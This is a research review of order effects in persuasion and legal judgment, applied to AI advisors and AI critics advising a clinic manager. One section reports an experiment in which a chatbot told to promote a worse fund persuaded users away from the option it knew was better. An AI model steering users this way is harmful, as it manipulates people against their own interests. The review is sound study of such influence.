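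With about 100 people in each condition, the third experiment could easily have missed a 10-point order effect among people who gave no rating in between. But the order effect was significantly larger with the rating than without it, in a comparison the researchers hadn't planned. They suggest that people want to be consistent, so someone who has just called research on homeopathy trustworthy can't easily dismiss what it concludes. Another explanation, based on the belief-adjustment model, is that the rating made people judge step by step.

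Either explanation would be relevant to AI products that ask users to rate an answer. If a manager rates the advisor's answer highly and a critic from the same company then disagrees, the manager may find it harder to dismiss the critic, having just endorsed the company's AI. This is a guess by analogy, since the participants rated a field of research, not an AI system.

In two preregistered experiments, reported in *Measurement Effects in Decision-Making*, Burns and Hohnemann found that a first argument counts for less once people have rated it. Burns and colleagues later reanalysed the data to compare positive and negative arguments. In the first experiment, 299 people read pairs of arguments for and against a change in behaviour. The first argument counted least when it favoured the change and people rated it immediately, as a manager would when scoring the advisor's recommendation before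 reading the critic.

The second experiment used four arguments at a time. When two positive arguments came before two negative ones, the final rating was about the same as if people had read only the negative ones. When the negative arguments came first, they still lowered the final rating. This result didn't depend on whether people gave ratings along the way. However, the participants were estimating how likely an average American was to change their behaviour, not making a decision of their own.

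### When the bad news comes second

The order of good and bad news also matters when professionals judge scientific evidence. The statistician Andrew Gelman had suggested that researchers hold on to the result of a small early study even after a larger one contradicts it. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* (Ernst, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2018) tested this by giving two hypothetical results to 298 researchers who had published in psychology journals and 365 psychology students. In one, a study of 40 people, a new treatment reduced the severity of panic attacks. In the other, a study of 200 people, it did no better than a placebo.

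Some participants read about the successful study first and others the failed one. After each study, they rated how strongly they believed that the treatment worked on a nine-point scale. Those who read about the success first ended up believing in the treatment less than the others did, the opposite of what Ernst and colleagues had expected.

The difference was about 1.07 standard deviations for researchers and 0.85 for students, which is large for an order effect. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, there is about a 78% chance that a randomly chosen researcher who read about the failure first would end up more convinced than one who read about it last.

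Among researchers, the difference came almost entirely from the failed study, which lowered their belief much more when it came second. The successful study raised their belief by about the same amount in either position. The belief-adjustment model can partly explain this, because a belief that has just risen has further to fall. But the model also implies that the successful study should have raised belief more when it came second, and among researchers it didn't. Students showed the same strong effect for the failed study and weaker signs of recency for the successful one.

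This is close to what happens when a critic follows an advisor. The manager hears the advisor's reason to trust the booking software, then the critic's reason to doubt it. If managers react as the researchers did, the critic's warning about patient records will reduce their trust more if it comes after the recommendation than if it comes before.

The comparison has limits. The failed study was five times as large as the successful one in both orders, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weak objection would have the same effect. Giving a rating after each study probably encouraged recency. Ernst and colleagues also think psychologists may have been especially sensitive to a failed replication because many prominent findings had failed to replicate in the years before the experiment. And it is somewhat reasonable to give extra weight to a study designed to check an earlier claim.

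The participants also saw the two results closer together than scientists normally would, according to one researcher. Ernst and colleagues suggest that people might anchor on the first result if they had time to get used to it before seeing the second. Miller and Campbell found the opposite when the messages were a week apart. Delaying the critic's review by a week could therefore help the critic if the manager has forgotten the advisor's case, or help the advisor if the manager has become attached to the plan.

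As a remedy, Ernst and colleagues recommend that readers imagine the results in the reverse order and adjust their judgement accordingly. They didn't test whether this works.

The failed study gave people new evidence. In *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017) instead tested the effect of a second message that contained no new facts. The experiment was preregistered, and the analysis included 1,212 people. Participants read about a governor who was running for re-election after budget cuts that put 10,000 jobs at risk. Some read that 40% of these jobs had been saved, and others that 60% had been lost. They rated the governor and the opponent, read the same fact in the other wording, and then rated both candidates again.

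Among participants who didn't know the candidates' parties, those who were told about jobs saved and then jobs lost moved about 20 points towards the opponent, while those told in the reverse order moved 12 points towards the governor. Telling people the candidates' parties made no detectable difference to this gap.

This is a clear example of displacement, because the second message changed people's preferences without giving them any new reason to change. But some of the movement may have come from the procedure. The second text was labelled as additional information, and participants may have taken the repeated questions as a hint to revise their answers. The experiment also measured how far each person moved, so it doesn't directly show how much the order affected their final preferences.

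For the clinic, the result suggests that a critic could turn the manager against the software just by rewording the advisor's facts. If the advisor reports that 90% of patient records will transfer, the critic can report that 10% won't. If the manager responds as the voters did, an advisor that then restated the 90% figure would probably win back only part of the manager's support.

### Second messages that don't answer the first

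In most of these experiments, the two messages each make their own case, and the second doesn't reply to the first. The experiments therefore measure the effect of coming second but not the effect of replying. An AI critic, by contrast, reads the advisor's recommendation and can attack its weakest point. The failed study in the experiment by Ernst and colleagues comes closest to a reply, since people in one condition read about it as an attempt to replicate the first study.

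Studies of two-sided messages have found that a message usually persuades people more if it raises and refutes opposing arguments than if it ignores them. Mentioning opposing arguments without refuting them sometimes makes a message less persuasive. A critic that answers the advisor's points may therefore have more influence than the second message did in the experiments with two opposed messages. But most of the studies of two-sided messages concern one speaker who presents both sides, so they don't show how much of the critic's advantage would disappear if the advisor could reply.

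Many of the experiments also asked questions with no right answer, so they can't show which order led to better judgements. The homeopathy experiments are an exception, because the scientific consensus was correct. Because of the recency effect, people who read the consensus last were more likely to reach the right conclusion than people who read it first.

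## Courtroom experiments with prosecution and defence

Criminal courts are probably the closest human parallel to an AI advisor followed by an AI critic. A prosecutor proposes a sentence, a defence lawyer who has heard the proposal argues against it, and a judge decides. The defence lawyer's speech usually answers the prosecutor's, whereas in most of the persuasion experiments the second message didn't answer the first. Sentences are also given in months, so researchers can measure how far each side moved the judge.

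The parallel is inexact because a judge knows that the prosecutor is partisan, while the clinic manager may take the AI advisor to be a neutral helper. In that respect, a probation officer who recommends a sentence is a better match for the advisor. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) cites a study of a Californian felony court where the officer's recommendation was the first information the judge received, and it heavily influenced the sentences. Judges also have a case file from which they can form their own opinion. Because there is rarely one correct sentence for a crime, most sentencing experiments can show who influenced the judge but not whether the judge was right to be influenced.

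### A defence that starts from the prosecution's number

In most Western countries, the defence recommends a sentence after the prosecution has demanded one. The later speech is meant to balance the earlier one. *The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) tested whether it does, and a review, *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), describes the experiment in more detail.

Legal professionals acting for the defence read the file of a rape case, the relevant law and a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison, then recommended a sentence. Their recommendations ranged from acquittal to 30 months, and were higher when the prosecutor had demanded 34 months. In the second part, judges and prosecutors took the role of the trial judge. Each read the same file, the prosecutor's demand, and the recommendation that one of the defence participants had made in response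 to that demand. Their sentences also rose with the prosecutor's demand. The 2005 paper attributes part of this effect to the defence's recommendation, and the review describes the recommendation as the main way the demand affected the sentences. So the defence, speaking last, failed to balance the prosecutor's influence and passed some of it on to the judge.

None of the defence participants reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. They described strategies such as demanding the lowest possible sentence, and Englich concludes that the prosecutor's number influenced them without their noticing. Their reports are fairly weak evidence for this. A lawyer might reasonably take a demand for 34 months as a sign that the court will see the case as serious, decide that asking for an acquittal would look unrealistic, and not think of this as accommodating anyone. Whatever the reason, the judge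 heard a weaker counterproposal when the prosecutor had asked for a longer sentence.

An AI critic could make the same concession by taking the advisor's estimate as its starting point. Suppose a critic working only from the clinic's records would estimate that the new software saves three hours a week. After reading the advisor's estimate of ten, it argues that seven is more realistic. A manager who gives both estimates equal weight then expects to save 8.5 hours, two more than if the critic had said three.

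The terms needn't be numbers. If the advisor compares two new suppliers and recommends one, the critic may list everything wrong with that supplier and never mention that the clinic could keep its old software. The manager would then miss the best option, despite having read a vigorous disagreement.

Englich and colleagues studied people, so whether AI critics behave the same way needs a separate test. A strategic critic might do the opposite, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's model, where a strategic advisor that expects a second opinion exaggerates in the other direction. Imhoff and Nickolaus similarly argue that in court the defence can choose a low number to offset the prosecution's, and that experienced, well-prepared lawyers shouldn't be easy to anchor. They didn't test this, however, and the legal professionals who took the defence's role in the 2005 experiment did move towards the prosecutor.

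One possible safeguard is to have the critic write down its own estimate before it reads the advisor's text and replies to it. The critic could still attack the weakest point in the recommendation, but the advisor couldn't influence the critic's estimate. None of the courtroom experiments tried this with the defence.

### How much of this is a mistake?

A sentencing demand can have a large effect on judges. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student took the role of prosecutor. Trial judges with more than 15 years of experience on average gave sentences almost eight months longer when the demand was 34 months than when it was 12, a difference of about a third of the gap between the demands.

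Their explanation is that people who consider a number begin by asking themselves whether it could be right, and so recall facts that fit it. Englich reports an experiment that supports this. Legal professionals determined the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded. Those who rolled a high demand were then quicker to recognise incriminating words than those who rolled a low one. In two related experiments, random demands also influenced sentencing.

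The results with random numbers are the least secure part of this research. They matter because, if random numbers affect sentences, a number can displace a judge's view without any reasons behind it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, found that anchoring remains large after a correction for publication bias, but that random numbers seem to have less effect or none. Imhoff and Nickolaus also mention a 2015 experiment, co-authored by Englich, in which relevant numbers affected sentences and clearly irrelevant ones did not.

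An AI advisor's estimate isn't random, so it probably influences people more than a dice roll would. This influence is also harder to call a mistake, because a manager may have good reason to think the estimate is informative, just as a judge may treat two legal experts' demands as useful information about the normal sentence for such a crime.

In unpublished work that Englich summarises, participants acting as judges read either the three strongest or the three weakest defence arguments, as rated earlier by experienced judges. They could tell strong arguments from weak ones, but argument strength had no detectable effect on their sentences, while the size of the prosecutor's demand did. If this holds for AI advice, a critic that explains well why ten hours is too optimistic may influence the manager less than one that only says three hours. Imhoff and Nickolaus raise a related question about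 defence lawyers who ask for an acquittal, which gives the judge no low number to set against the prosecution's.

### The same demands in both orders

Englich's review suggests that defendants might be better off if their lawyers spoke first. It reports that judges gave lower sentences when the defence made its demand before the prosecution did, even though both demands stayed the same. In a shoplifting case where the defence always asked for one month, whether the prosecutor demanded three months or nine affected the sentence only when the prosecutor spoke first.

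Imhoff and Nickolaus then ran a preregistered test with 475 German law students and found no such advantage. The students read a detailed file about a man who walked into a bar, saw his partner kissing someone else, and killed that person with a blow to the head from a glass bottle. Everyone agreed that the crime was manslaughter, for which German law allows a very wide range of sentences. The students read closing speeches from both sides, then the law, and chose a prison sentence.

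There were three pairs of demands, each in both orders, making six conditions. Figures in the table are in months, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Prosecution demands | Defence demands | Average demand | Mean sentence, prosecution first | Mean sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 90 | 89.5 (14.1) | 87.9 (21.1) |
| 153 | 75 | 114 | 102.9 (26.7) | 102.6 (26.3) |
| 153 | 27 | 90 | 84.7 (30.9) | 85.8 (28.4) |

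Sentences were longest when the average of the two demands was highest, and the order of the demands made no detectable difference in any of the three pairs. Students who read the demand for 153 months first would have given the longest sentences if the first demand had dominated, and those who read it last would have done so if the last demand had dominated.

Averaged over the three pairs, sentences were only 0.2 months longer when the prosecution went first. A rough calculation from the standard deviations gives a margin of error of about 4.5 months either way. That is small when the demands were 30 to 126 months apart, which makes this null result more informative than many. The two sides had similar influence. Each extra month the prosecution demanded added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's demand added about 0.37.

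This result is compatible with a defence that drifts towards the prosecution, because Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote both demands themselves, so the prosecution's number couldn't affect the defence's. Their experiment tests whether readers favour the first or the second demand, while the 2005 experiment tests how the first speaker affects the second. Both effects can matter at once. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a defence lawyer asks for 0.4 months more for every extra month the prosecution demands. Using the students' weights, each extra month the prosecution demands would then add 0.29 + 0.37 × 0.4, or about 0.44 months, to the sentence. The prosecution would have about 50% more influence than its own weight of 0.29, even though the judge has no preference for the first speaker.

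The conflict with Englich's own order tests is harder to resolve. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that many earlier studies asked participants whether a demand was too high or too low before they chose a sentence. This question alone may produce or strengthen anchoring, and real courts don't ask it. The students didn't have to answer it. Showing users of an AI product the question "Does ten hours sound about right?" before the critic's reply could therefore strengthen the effect of the advisor's number. Yet the research on interim ratings described earlier suggests that rating the advisor's proposal would help the critic. Perhaps comparing a number with their own guess makes people think of reasons for the number, while rating a whole proposal gives the critic a clear opinion to overturn. This explanation is speculative, because no experiment described here compares the two kinds of question.

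The students also judged an imaginary case from written material. The first demand was at the top of one page and the second on the back, so they couldn't see both at once but could turn back and reread. Being able to reread may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that real judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide. A manager with both AI texts on the screen is in a similar position.

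### What an average can hide

The standard deviations in the table suggest that the students didn't all respond in the same way. The first and third rows have the same average demand, 90 months, and similar mean sentences. But the sentences varied more when the demands were far apart than when they were close together. The standard deviation rose from about 14 months to about 31 when the prosecution spoke first, and from about 21 to 28 when the defence spoke first.

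If every student had averaged the two demands, the distance between them shouldn't have mattered. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students started from the high demand and others from the low one. On this view, the average is balanced even though each student was pulled to one side.

The students can't have been pulled all the way to 27 or 153 months. If half had adopted each figure, the standard deviation would have been 63 months, about twice what it was. The spread could also have arisen because students all used both demands but weighted them differently, or because two demands ten years apart made them less sure what a normal sentence was. The standard deviations alone can't separate these explanations.

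Whichever is right, order can change many individual decisions without changing the average. In a hypothetical group of 100 clinic managers, 50 follow whichever AI speaks first and 50 follow whichever speaks last. If the advisor goes first, 50 accept the software and 50 reject it. If the critic goes first, every manager makes the opposite decision, but the totals are the same, so the measured order effect is zero.

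The totals would also be 50 and 50 in both orders if 50 cautious managers always sided with the critic and 50 managers keen on new software always sided with the advisor. In that case, nobody's decision would depend on the order. The law students' sentences fit either case, because each student saw only one order.

Testing the same people in both orders would help, but they tend to remember the case. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* with 52 psychology students, who judged six criminal cases and then judged them again three weeks later with the names changed. Each case also had either a different order or a different number of ratings the second time. Many students still recognised the cases.

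AI products may make this easier to study. A manager who handles dozens of routine purchase requests a month could see the advisor first for a random half of them and the critic first for the rest. With enough decisions, a company could estimate whether each manager tends to follow the first speaker or the last, without repeating a case. It should also measure how much the decisions vary, since Imhoff and Nickolaus warn that demands that are far apart could make verdicts more volatile. A critic with an extreme position might leave the average decision unchanged while making the outcome depend more on which manager receives the request.

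### When to ask for a view

Qiao and Lagnado asked whether order effects depend on when people have to give an opinion. In their first study, 159 participants read a fictional case that resembled that of Sally Clark, an English mother whom a jury wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. The prosecution and defence each had four pieces of evidence. One group judged the defendant's guilt after every piece, and the other after reading each side's complete set.

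People who judged after every piece of evidence put the final probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. Their verdicts showed the same recency effect. Among people who judged whole sets of evidence, the order made no significant difference to estimates or verdicts.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a whole. The final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, which wasn't a significant difference. Qiao and Lagnado infer that recency arises when people judge the last side's evidence piece by piece. But the study was small, and its results are compatible with a recency effect of up to about 15 points. If their explanation is right, recency should return when people judge the first side's evidence as a whole and the second side's piece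 by piece, but they didn't test this.

This suggests that the clinic should show the critic's objections together. An interface that shows them one at a time, with buttons to accept or dismiss each, would have the manager judge piece by piece at the end, which is where Qiao and Lagnado found a recency effect.

Removing the order effect doesn't guarantee a good judgement. Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of guilt their answers implied. People who judged whole sets and read the defence last estimated a 50% probability of guilt, but their answers implied 63%. They seem to have given the defence's evidence more weight than they thought it deserved, though they may instead have struggled to answer the questions about four pieces of evidence at once.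 People who judged piece by piece gave estimates closer to what their answers implied, despite the recency effect.

The first study can't show whether it helps to ask for only one judgement, at the very end, because even the people who judged whole sets gave an opinion twice, once after each side. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) provides a better test. In its second study, 332 people judged an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. They could see each piece of evidence only once. About half of them also had to say, halfway through, which verdict they were leaning towards.

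The study's regression estimates imply that, without the halfway question, 28% of people convicted when the evidence for innocence came last and 55% convicted when the incriminating evidence came last. With the question, the figures were 33% and 58%. Both groups showed strong recency, and asking for an early opinion made almost no difference. A later journal version, *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020), adds that people came to see the evidence as fitting their verdict better, but that this didn't explain the order effect.

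The difference from the whole-set result may come from how people saw the evidence. Qiao and Lagnado showed one group a side's four pieces together, whereas Engel and colleagues had people go through the evidence without going back. People who read this way may update their opinion after every piece even if nobody asks for it, as Hogarth and Einhorn expected with complex material.

Engel and colleagues conclude that the defence should speak last, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In the case they tested, though, the recency effect in favour of the defence probably led to more wrong verdicts. They had designed the first study's evidence so that the calculated probability of guilt was more than 99.9%, and the second study changed only details. Their reasoning about which mistake is worse also applies to a critic. If buying bad software would cost the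 clinic far more than missing out on good software, the manager might accept a critic that wins slightly too often. If both mistakes cost about the same, this argument for giving the critic the last word doesn't apply.

### Professional judges and the order of the evidence

Professional experience doesn't seem to remove order effects. In their main experiment, Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of six real Polish cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating and an exonerating part. Participants read the summaries on paper wherever they liked, and for half of the cases they also rated the suspect's guilt after the first part.

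All four groups showed recency. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order changed the final rating by 0.21 for people without legal training, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, but with so few prosecutors and attorneys, the experiment could easily have missed real ones. The order effect was larger when people had also rated the first part. Engel and colleagues found no such increase when they asked for an early opinion, although stating a leaning isn't quite the same as giving a rating on a ten-point scale.

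The size of the effect varied widely between cases and was largest, at 0.29, in a case about drug possession. In one part, a quick police test indicated that a powder was amphetamine, and the suspect confessed to buying some. In the other, a laboratory found that the powder contained no amphetamine or any other banned drug. The laboratory result should have settled the matter whether it came first or second, yet people who read it first rated the suspect as much more guilty than those who read the parts in the opposite order. There was no order effect in a case about a stolen phone, where the two parts disagreed mainly about whether the thief had an accomplice. These results suggest that a critic may gain most from speaking last when it flatly contradicts the advisor, even if the advisor's text already contains the decisive fact.

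People in this experiment could reread the material, just like the German law students, so rereading alone can't explain why the students showed no order effect. The experiments also differed in what changed places:

| Experiment | What changed places | When people gave a view | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imhoff and Nickolaus | Closing speeches | At the end | None detected |
| Qiao and Lagnado, piece by piece | Evidence | After each piece | Recency |
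| Qiao and Lagnado, whole sets | Evidence | After each side | None detected |
| Engel and colleagues | Evidence | At the end, or also halfway | Recency, similar in both groups |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | Evidence | At the end, or also halfway | Recency, larger with a halfway rating |

The law students had read the whole case file before they saw either demand, and the speeches only told them what each side wanted and why. In the other experiments, people were still learning the facts while the two sides took turns. Someone who already knows the facts may have less reason to rely on whichever speaker they heard last. This explanation is only plausible, because the experiments also differed in their participants, their cases and whether people chose a sentence or judged guilt.

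It would be easy to try with AI advice. The clinic's software could show the manager the supplier's contract terms and the state of the patient records before either system argues about them, and ask for a decision only after both have finished. Asking once probably helps somewhat, but Engel and colleagues found strong recency among people who judged only at the end, so it isn't enough on its own. To learn how opinions change along the way, a company could ask a small random sample of managers for an early view and ask the rest only at the end.

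## Experiments that add a second AI opinion to AI advice

### How far one AI advisor can steer a choice

People who ask a chatbot for advice may not realise that it has been told to promote one option. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) measured how much influence this gives whoever writes the chatbot's instructions.

Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Which fund was better depended only on how much the person had already decided to invest, not on how the market moved. The first fund was better for someone investing 50 units per period, and the second for someone investing 100. In both cases the worse fund paid only about 2% less, so the mistake cost little and was hard to spot.

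Among participants who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Others exchanged up to ten messages with an advisor promoting a randomly chosen fund. The table gives the share of these participants who then chose the better fund.

| Advisor | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

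The same chatbot raised the share of good choices by about 24 percentage points or cut it by about 29, depending on its instructions. People who used the bank's version knew that the bank stood to gain from their choice, but knowing this made no detectable difference. They didn't know which fund the bank wanted them to pick, so they couldn't tell which way to correct.

This experiment had no critic, but the result matters for critics because they too are told which side to take. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time, yet it could talk people out of choosing that fund. If an advisor is right and a critic argues against it as persuasively as this chatbot did, the critic could do as much damage as a dishonest advisor. The experiment did not test how much of that influence would remain when another AI argues the opposite.

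### A second opinion on the same screen

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested what happens when people get a second opinion alongside an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave an answer for each review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the answer of another crowd worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer. Neither answer came with reasons. Depending on the group, the workers agreed with the AI on roughly 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

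Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. With the workers who agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Accuracy didn't change significantly, because the smaller effect applied to three times as many reviews. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the cases, these figures imply

$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx 12\,(1-a) - 6.1\,a$$

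in percentage points. For the AI in the experiment, with $a = 0.75$, this gives a loss of about 1.6 points. The second opinion would break even with an AI that is right 66% of the time, and would cost about 4 points with one that is right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that people react in the same way to better and worse AIs, which the experiment didn't test. But it does suggest that a second opinion of fixed quality becomes less useful as the advisor improves.

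In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. The opinions still came from the crowd workers, so this tested only the label, which made no detectable difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and over-reliance fell significantly in three of them. Accuracy fell significantly in two, including the group that was told the opinions came from a second AI and saw them agree with the first AI most of the time.

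### Is this displacement?

Displacement would produce this pattern, because people who adopt whatever the second opinion says will reject more of the AI's wrong answers but also more of its right ones. To see how closely the results match, we can convert the first experiment's regression estimates into the chance that a typical participant followed the AI. The ranges cover the three groups of workers.

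| Second opinion | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agreed with the AI | 83–84% | 64–71% |
| Disagreed with the AI | 67–73% | 49–59% |

Participants usually stayed with the AI even when the second opinion disagreed. If they had simply swapped the AI's answer for the second opinion, the bottom row would be close to zero and the middle row close to 100%. Agreement didn't make them follow the AI more, and when the AI was wrong, they followed it less even if the second opinion agreed with it, which swapping can't explain. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the overall rate of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy.

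Some people may still have adopted the second opinion because of how it was presented, but this experiment can't identify them because both answers appeared together and the researchers didn't vary their order. The second opinion also contained no reasons, so the experiment can't separate people who responded to reasons from people who responded to the disagreement itself. Trusting the AI somewhat less when another source disagrees is sensible.

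Disagreement from a more accurate source should lower people's reliance on the AI more, but the participants were bad at adjusting for accuracy. The reported agreement rates imply that the workers who agreed with the AI most were right on about 72% of the reviews, while those who agreed least were right on about 42%, which is worse than chance. When the AI was right, disagreement from the less accurate workers lowered participants' reliance on it almost as much as disagreement from the more accurate ones.

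They may have had little else to rely on. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in just under three minutes. Someone reading every review in that time would have to read almost 2,000 words a minute, so the results mostly describe people who were skimming. They may apply better to a clinic manager who handles dozens of purchase requests in a morning than to one who spends an afternoon studying the booking software.

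### Second opinions on request

In the third experiment, 336 people did the same task, but those with access to second opinions had to click a button to see one. The AI's answer was visible from the start, so anyone who asked for a second opinion saw it last.

Only a little over a third of the people with the button ever used it. Among everyone who had it, under-reliance rose, while over-reliance and accuracy didn't change significantly. The results were more promising for the 31 people who asked at least once and whose second opinions came from the workers who agreed with the AI most. They followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and their under-reliance didn't rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those without the button, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 44 people who asked and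 got opinions from the workers who agreed least, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, as before.

The result may be better because people ask for help when they suspect that the AI is wrong. In the more successful group, people asked slightly more often when it was wrong (51% against 47%), but the evidence for this difference is weak. The comparison was also exploratory, and people who look for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with. Matching them on age, education and test scores can't fully correct for this.

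### Two AI estimates at once

Alongside their model of strategic advice, Liu and Sinchaisri ran an experiment in which 69 people played a city manager and forecast numbers such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. In some rounds, participants made a first forecast, saw recommendations from a workplace AI and a personal AI together, and then forecast again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance.

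On average, people gave weight to both recommendations and about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. Suppose the clinic manager expects the software to save six hours a week, the advisor's forecast is ten and the critic's is three. If the manager weights all three equally, the final forecast is about 6.3 hours. If the critic's forecast completely replaced the other two, it would be three.

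This is some of the better evidence that people blend AI opinions. But like the averages from the German law students, it could also reflect some people moving mostly towards one AI and others mostly towards the other. The AIs also didn't debate which of the two numbers was right, so neither had the last word.

In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. Some didn't try, and others failed. An optional critic may therefore have little effect because many people never read it.

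### A lone dissenter on a panel

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, varied the number of AI advisors. In their first study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation.

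People with three AIs were more accurate than people with one on the income task (about 74% against 71%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. People with five AIs were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task.

The cases where the AIs disagreed are more relevant to a critic. The next table covers panels of three AIs and cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's. "Split" means one AI dissented.

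| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous | Split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one AI dissented, people were much better at resisting a wrong majority but much worse at accepting a correct one, so less over-reliance again came with more under-reliance. In these cases of initial disagreement, final answers were no more accurate with a dissenter than without one, and they were slightly less accurate on income.

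On panels of five, a single dissenter also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending task (38% of the time, down from 67%) and the dating task (42%, down from 65%). When the panel split three to two, reading the advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

Part of this caution was justified. The splits arose naturally, probably more often on hard cases, rather than from researchers assigning an AI to dissent, and a split panel's majority view is weaker evidence than a unanimous one. Unlike a critic, the dissenter hadn't seen the other AIs' advice and wasn't trying to rebut it.

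Participants read the AIs' advice one at a time, so the dissenting AI could come first, last or in between. Tsuchiya and Baba don't report whether its position mattered. Reanalysing the split cases by the dissenter's position might be an easy first test of displacement. The reanalysis would need to separate people who switched to the dissenter's answer from those who already agreed with it, because the published measures cover only movement towards the majority.

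### AI devil's advocates

Most experiments with critics in an assigned role have not included an AI advisor. Chiang and colleagues' study of groups is an exception, and the group members could also argue back.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI critic that challenged a human majority instead of an AI advisor. Twelve groups of four discussed whom to promote or which company to hire as a partner. Each group had three "senior" members, who believed they could decide a bonus for the "junior" member. In one of the two discussions, an AI posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

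On seven-point scales, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.1 to about 5.6 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.3 to 5.9. People's sense that they could speak freely didn't change significantly. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether groups adopted the AI's arguments, and they describe its influence as mainly indirect. One senior member reported increasingly ignoring the AI. These ratings are weak evidence about displacement, since people could be satisfied whether they had weighed the critic's points, copied them or ignored them.

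The design experiment by Han and Martelaro comes closer to measuring adoption. Fifteen of its 45 students drafted a new version of a city website for reporting problems such as potholes, read two rounds of four objections from an AI critic, and revised their drafts. They edited 1.9 ideas on average, compared with 0.5 among students who reflected alone. Students who worked through written prompts edited 1.6, which wasn't significantly different from the critic group.

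The researchers could trace some of the changes to particular objections. One student deleted two features that favoured the website's most active users after the critic raised a concern about fairness. But of the objections they tagged, the students labelled only about half as useful and a quarter as not useful, and 11 of the 15 students marked some of their own ideas as closed to further criticism before the second round. They seem to have chosen among the objections rather than adopted the critic's whole view. Han and Martelaro still worry that people may treat each objection as an item on a to-do list. The task also had no correct answer to check the revisions against.

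The students' ability to steer the critic may have helped them resist it. An AI that replies to a person's own choice and gets the last word can be harder to resist, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). In one condition, people decided first, and then an AI explained why its recommendation was better than their choice. Earlier research had found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but these people over-relied on the AI about as much as those who got an ordinary one-sided explanation. The researchers suspect that addressing people's decisions directly made the AI more persuasive.

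That study also found that comparing the recommendation with an alternative didn't reduce over-reliance. Whenever the AI's recommendation was wrong, the alternative was even worse. A critic that must always oppose the advisor could have the same problem. If the advisor recommends the wrong supplier and the critic argues for a worse one, hearing both doesn't help the manager find the right one.

### The missing test of order

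There doesn't seem to be any published experiment in which people hear an AI advisor and an AI critic, with the order varied at random. The existing studies each lack at least one part of it:

| Study | Did the second opinion or critic come last? | Could anyone answer it? | Did the researchers measure adoption of its view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, first two experiments | No, both opinions appeared together | No | Yes |
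| Lu and colleagues, third experiment | Yes, if people asked for it | No | Yes |
| Liu and Sinchaisri | No, both numbers appeared together | No | Yes, as a weight |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Sometimes | No | Only as reliance on the majority |
| Lee and colleagues | No, discussion continued | Yes, group members could | No |
| Han and Martelaro | Yes, before the final revision | Partly, students could reject points and steer the second round | Partly, through edits and labels |

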